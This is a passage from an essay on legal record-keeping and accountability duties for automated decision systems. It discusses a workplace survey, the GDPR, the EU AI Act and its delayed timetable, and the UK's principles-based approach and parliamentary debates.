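Of the respondents, 87% said their organisation already recorded information about its system automatically, and 47% said it kept some records by hand. Respondents could choose several reasons for keeping records. 74% chose monitoring or improving the system's performance, 47% chose monitoring or improving the performance of staff, and only 31% chose legal and regulatory compliance.

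Fifty-eight per cent of respondents said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 people called the changes positive. Some said that colleagues had become more careful. But 23 respondents reported that employees had resisted the record-keeping or tried to evade it. One described people making "mass changes to information" to meet their targets, then reversing them after the audit. Others mentioned depressed colleagues and an "Orwellian feeling".

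These figures are rough. Even with a random sample of 100, the 23% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and this sample wasn't random. Most respondents had no more than five years' experience, so some may not have known why their legal department wanted a record, and the 31% could be too low. They were also reporting on their own workplaces. Someone who falsifies records may not admit it, and a manager may call a change positive when the staff wouldn't. The 15% who thought their organisation was failing to record something it should may also be too low, because people can't report a gap they haven't noticed.

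The results give mixed support to the case for legal duties. Organisations already keep records without being legally required to, so a legal duty would rarely have to start from nothing. But a log that helps an engineer improve a model won't necessarily explain why the council held Dana's addresses against her. The law's main contribution would be to require records that outsiders need and to give those outsiders access. Obligations may change what organisations record, since 16% of respondents said their organisation had to record information it would prefer not to, though some of those obligations came from contracts.

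Such a duty would have to account for this resistance. If a regulator checked only that the records exist, the employees who reversed their changes after the audit would pass. The regulator would need to compare the records with other evidence, and the organisation would need logs that staff can't alter unnoticed. Stopping managers from using the records to rank their staff would also help, because an officer who expects a note to count against them has a reason to leave it out. Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations adopt such limits as internal policy, though a manager could drop a policy more easily than a legal rule.

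The survey didn't compare legal duties with companies' own rules, so it can't show whether legal duties provoke more resistance. It does suggest that people misunderstand the legal duties they already have. One respondent believed that the GDPR and other regulations require "endless retention" of business records, but one of the GDPR's basic principles is that organisations should keep personal data no longer than they need it.

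## How far do UK and EU rules match this position?

Between them, Singh and his co-authors want the law to provide four things: a defined duty, a named organisation that owes it, records that outsiders can use, and a forum that can impose consequences. For a tool like the one that scored Dana, EU law sets out most of this, but the most relevant duties don't apply until December 2027. The UK has no general AI statute. It relies on older laws, such as data protection and equality law, and on principles that regulators apply in their own sectors.

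### What does the GDPR require?

Suppose Dana's council is in the Netherlands. It decides why and how to use her data, so it is the "controller" under the GDPR, and there is little doubt that it owes the duty. Article 22 bars the council from making significant decisions about her by machine alone, unless a law authorises it, a contract makes it necessary or she explicitly consents.

An officer spent nine seconds approving Dana's refusal, so the council would say that a human decided. That argument got weaker in December 2023, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This brings the GDPR closer to the group's broad definition of ADM, though a score that officers weigh against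 other evidence still falls outside Article 22.

In February 2025 the court also settled much of the argument about explanations. A phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrets must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see. The Australian tenant who couldn't find out how a system calculated rental subsidies had no such way to get an explanation.

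The GDPR is weaker on records. Article 30 requires a general description of what an organisation does with personal data, and Article 35 requires an impact assessment before risky processing. Neither would make the council record what the officer did with Dana's score or why the cut-off is 40. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country may exempt its public bodies.

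These rules may also change under a separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR. The Commission's 2025 draft would make it easier to justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract. EU governments were due to vote on the proposal on 29 June 2026 but postponed because they disagreed about its content, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### What does the AI Act add?

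The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, puts duties on the companies that build systems ("providers") and the organisations that use them ("deployers"). Its strictest duties short of a ban apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these, including tools for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. The Dutch council's tool would almost certainly count as high-risk.

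The software company would have to manage risks (Article 9), check its training data (Article 10), write technical documentation (Article 11) and build in automatic logging (Article 12). The council would have to assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep its logs and tell applicants that it was using it (Article 26). As a public body it would also have to assess the effect on people's rights before first use (Article 27). Dana could ask the council to explain the tool's role in her refusal (Article 86). (Chappidi and colleagues cite the Act by the numbering of the 2021 proposal, in which the deployer's duties were in Article 29.)

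This matches the model-building part of the group's table of records well, but the rest less closely. The documentation goes to regulators, and Dana has no general right to see it. The council only has to keep logs for six months unless another law requires longer, so evidence that one officer agreed with 300 scores in a row could be gone before anyone looked for the pattern. The Act also doesn't require the council to record why it wanted a scoring tool.

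The Act does more about supply chains. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to give documentation to companies that build on them. Both provisions help an organisation see a step further along the chain, and a small customer doesn't have to bargain for this help. They resemble what Cobbe, Veale and Singh wanted in 2023, though this doesn't show that their paper influenced the Act. Their doubts about risk management apply here too, because the Act assigns duties according to how risky a system is.

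Many of these duties have yet to take effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and separate from the proposal to amend the GDPR, came into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties were due to start. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates for high-risk systems, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the date for the new bans. The bans and model duties already in force still apply, according to the law firm Steptoe.

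| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, such as those on social scoring (Article 5), and a duty on staff training (Article 4) |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models (Articles 53 and 55) |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine (Article 50) |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material (Article 5) |
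| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including benefits, hiring and credit tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The EU delayed the high-risk rules because the technical standards setting out how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that would check compliance. Enforcing the rules before companies knew how to meet them would have been unfair and probably ineffective. But someone wrongly rejected by a hiring tool in 2026 can't use those rules, more than two years after the Act became law.

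The Omnibus also softened Article 4, which used to require organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to "take measures to support" that knowledge, which makes a breach much harder to prove. Other changes strengthen oversight. More organisations may now use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, so a council could check whether its tool treats one group worse. The Commission's AI Office also gets a bigger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

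The delay shows that binding law can be unstable too. But it required a published proposal and the agreement of the European Parliament and national governments, whereas Google was able to dissolve its ethics board without anyone else's agreement.

### Can people in the EU get compensation?

The AI Act lets people complain to a regulator but gives them no right to damages. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to fill part of this gap. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output unless the company proved otherwise. This was close to what the group wants from records, because a company that kept none would have found it harder to defend itself. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement.

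A new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. People can claim without proving that the manufacturer was careless, and courts can order disclosure. But it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone who loses a job or a home because of a bad score would still have to rely on the GDPR's right to compensation or on national law.

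### Why did the UK choose principles?

British governments had leaned towards light regulation for years before ChatGPT. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) trace the policy through official papers in *From Turing to Tomorrow*. After Brexit, Boris Johnson's government called its approach "pro-innovation". In a July 2022 paper, it told existing regulators to focus on serious risks and to prefer guidance or voluntary measures to new burdens. It also said that the UK should regulate how people use AI rather than the technology itself. Ministers already knew the drawbacks, since their 2021 strategy had warned of inconsistent rules and overlapping regulators.

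The March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

The government asked regulators to apply these principles within their existing powers and chose not to put them in statute. It argued that rigid requirements could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond as the technology changed. It expected to later require regulators by law to "have due regard" to the principles, but no government has done so.

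The principles are therefore soft law. They are addressed to regulators, and they name no records that anyone must keep.

The best evidence for the UK approach is that some older laws work well on AI. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of facial recognition. Equality law requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect different groups, and the police had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer's wish to keep its training data secret didn't excuse them. Parliament had written this equality duty without facial recognition in mind. The duty would also apply to Dana's council, and because most people who flee violent partners are women, she might have a discrimination claim. But the facial recognition case needed a determined claimant, who won only on appeal.

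### Has the UK made public bodies keep usable records?

The UK's closest thing to a record-keeping duty made for AI is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Public bodies fill in a form about each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public. The form covers the tool's purpose, supplier and data, how people oversee it and who is responsible for it. The government publishes the completed forms, so a journalist or lawyer can read them without having to request them.

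The form would have answered several of Dana's lawyer's questions, but councils like hers are only encouraged to use it. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in 2024, and later for some of their agencies, through policy rather than legislation. Compliance was poor at first. The Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, reported that only 33 records had been published by January 2025. A department that publishes nothing may face embarrassing questions from MPs, which is a form of political accountability, but the standard carries no penalty.

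### Did the 2025 Act weaken protection?

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with new rules, which took effect in February 2026. Under the old rules, an organisation could make a significant decision by machine alone only in a few situations. Now it usually can, as long as it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. The old restrictions largely remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

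There is a reasonable case for this change. The old rule encouraged organisations to have someone just click "approve" at the end of the process, which protected nobody. People probably don't mind a machine approving their applications in seconds, and they can ask for a human if it refuses them.

The new rights apply only to automated decisions, defined as those with no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that phrase means. Dana gets all the new safeguards if the officer's nine seconds don't count as meaningful, and none if they do. To show which rules apply, she would need the council's log of how long the officer spent.

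In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for stronger protection. The committee said in its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), that having a person in the process does not by itself make their involvement meaningful.

### Do regulators enforce the law they have?

Data protection law provides everything the group asks for in a forum. The ICO can demand information, order an organisation to stop and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. It sometimes uses these powers well, as in February 2024, when it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to check the attendance of more than 2,000 workers.

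The ICO is much gentler with public bodies. Since 2022 it has preferred to reprimand them and has kept fines for the most serious cases. The Commissioner argued that a fine on a hospital or council takes money from the people who use it. That is a fair point about fines, but it doesn't explain why the ICO chose not to open a formal investigation after the Ministry of Defence leaked the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. In November 2025 more than 70 academics, lawyers and campaign groups asked MPs to look into what they called a "collapse in enforcement activity".

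Strong enforcement can also come too late. In December 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million for using childcare benefit applicants' nationality in a discriminatory way. By then the wider benefits scandal had ruined thousands of families and brought down the government.

Lack of funding is part of the problem. At least 13 UK regulators have some responsibility for AI, and those that appeared before the human rights committee in February 2026 called for more funding and closer cooperation, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Passing a new law wouldn't be enough to solve this unless it came with a budget. But underfunding isn't an argument for unenforceable principles, since an underfunded regulator can at least act on its worst cases.

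### The argument in Parliament

On 4 June 2026 the House of Lords held a short debate on whether the UK needs an AI law that covers every sector. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who has introduced private bills on the subject, opened the debate. He complained that employers' AI rejects young job applicants who don't know it was involved and have little redress if they find out (Hansard, 2026).

Baroness Lloyd, the minister, defended the existing approach. She argued that because AI has so many uses, regulators who know their own sectors are the best judges of its risks. The government had written to 19 regulators in January to ask how they would enable safe innovation. Lord Young, a Conservative, added that red tape favours big companies with compliance departments over small rivals. Anthropic had given its Mythos model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing, which he thought showed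 that companies have commercial reasons to be careful.

Lloyd's argument is strongest where there is a capable regulator, as in medicine. Holmes asked what happens in areas that have none. Lloyd replied that regulation has to balance consistency against context, which did not answer his question. Even some sceptical peers wanted legislation. Lord Harper opposed a single AI regulator but supported a short law requiring existing regulators to adopt the principles, much as the 2023 white paper had anticipated.

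Later events have weakened Young's point about voluntary testing. In October the AI minister, Narayan, told MPs that the government had spent weeks working with AI companies and the US government to keep the Institute's access to models before release (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). A legal right of access would strengthen Britain's position, though a US company could respond by not releasing its model there.

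The human rights committee came much closer to the group's view. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it called the current law "patchy and confused" and complained that powerful developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Cobbe, Veale and Singh had described the same imbalance three years earlier. The committee wanted an AI Bill with duties along the supply chain, graded by each organisation's role and how serious the risk is. It also wanted a single regulator that could impose penalties.

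Under the proposals described in Rijo (2026), *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, Parliament would put broad principles in the statute and leave the detail to codes of practice, which are quicker to update. This would address much of the worry that law goes out of date. High-risk systems would also need approval before use. That is more than the group asks for in its main papers, and it would be expensive if the regulator were slow.

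The government replied on 20 November, six days late, and emphasised the role of existing regulators. Two days earlier, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had published another critical report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It lists gaps in the rules for the most advanced AI, including compulsory incident reporting, a power to stop dangerous systems, and liability and redress.

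Ministers have moved faster on security. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October they proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The clause would create a forum with real powers over developers, but the Bill is about protecting essential services, so it wouldn't help someone challenge a refusal of housing support.

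In 2024 Labour promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful AI models. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that international principles should come before a dedicated AI Bill. He hopes that the G20 countries will agree a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, covering human oversight, transparency and incident reporting, independent evaluation and beneficial uses of AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that there is no timetable for the Bill. Until countries wrote such a compact into their own law, a person harmed by an AI system couldn't sue anyone for breaking it.
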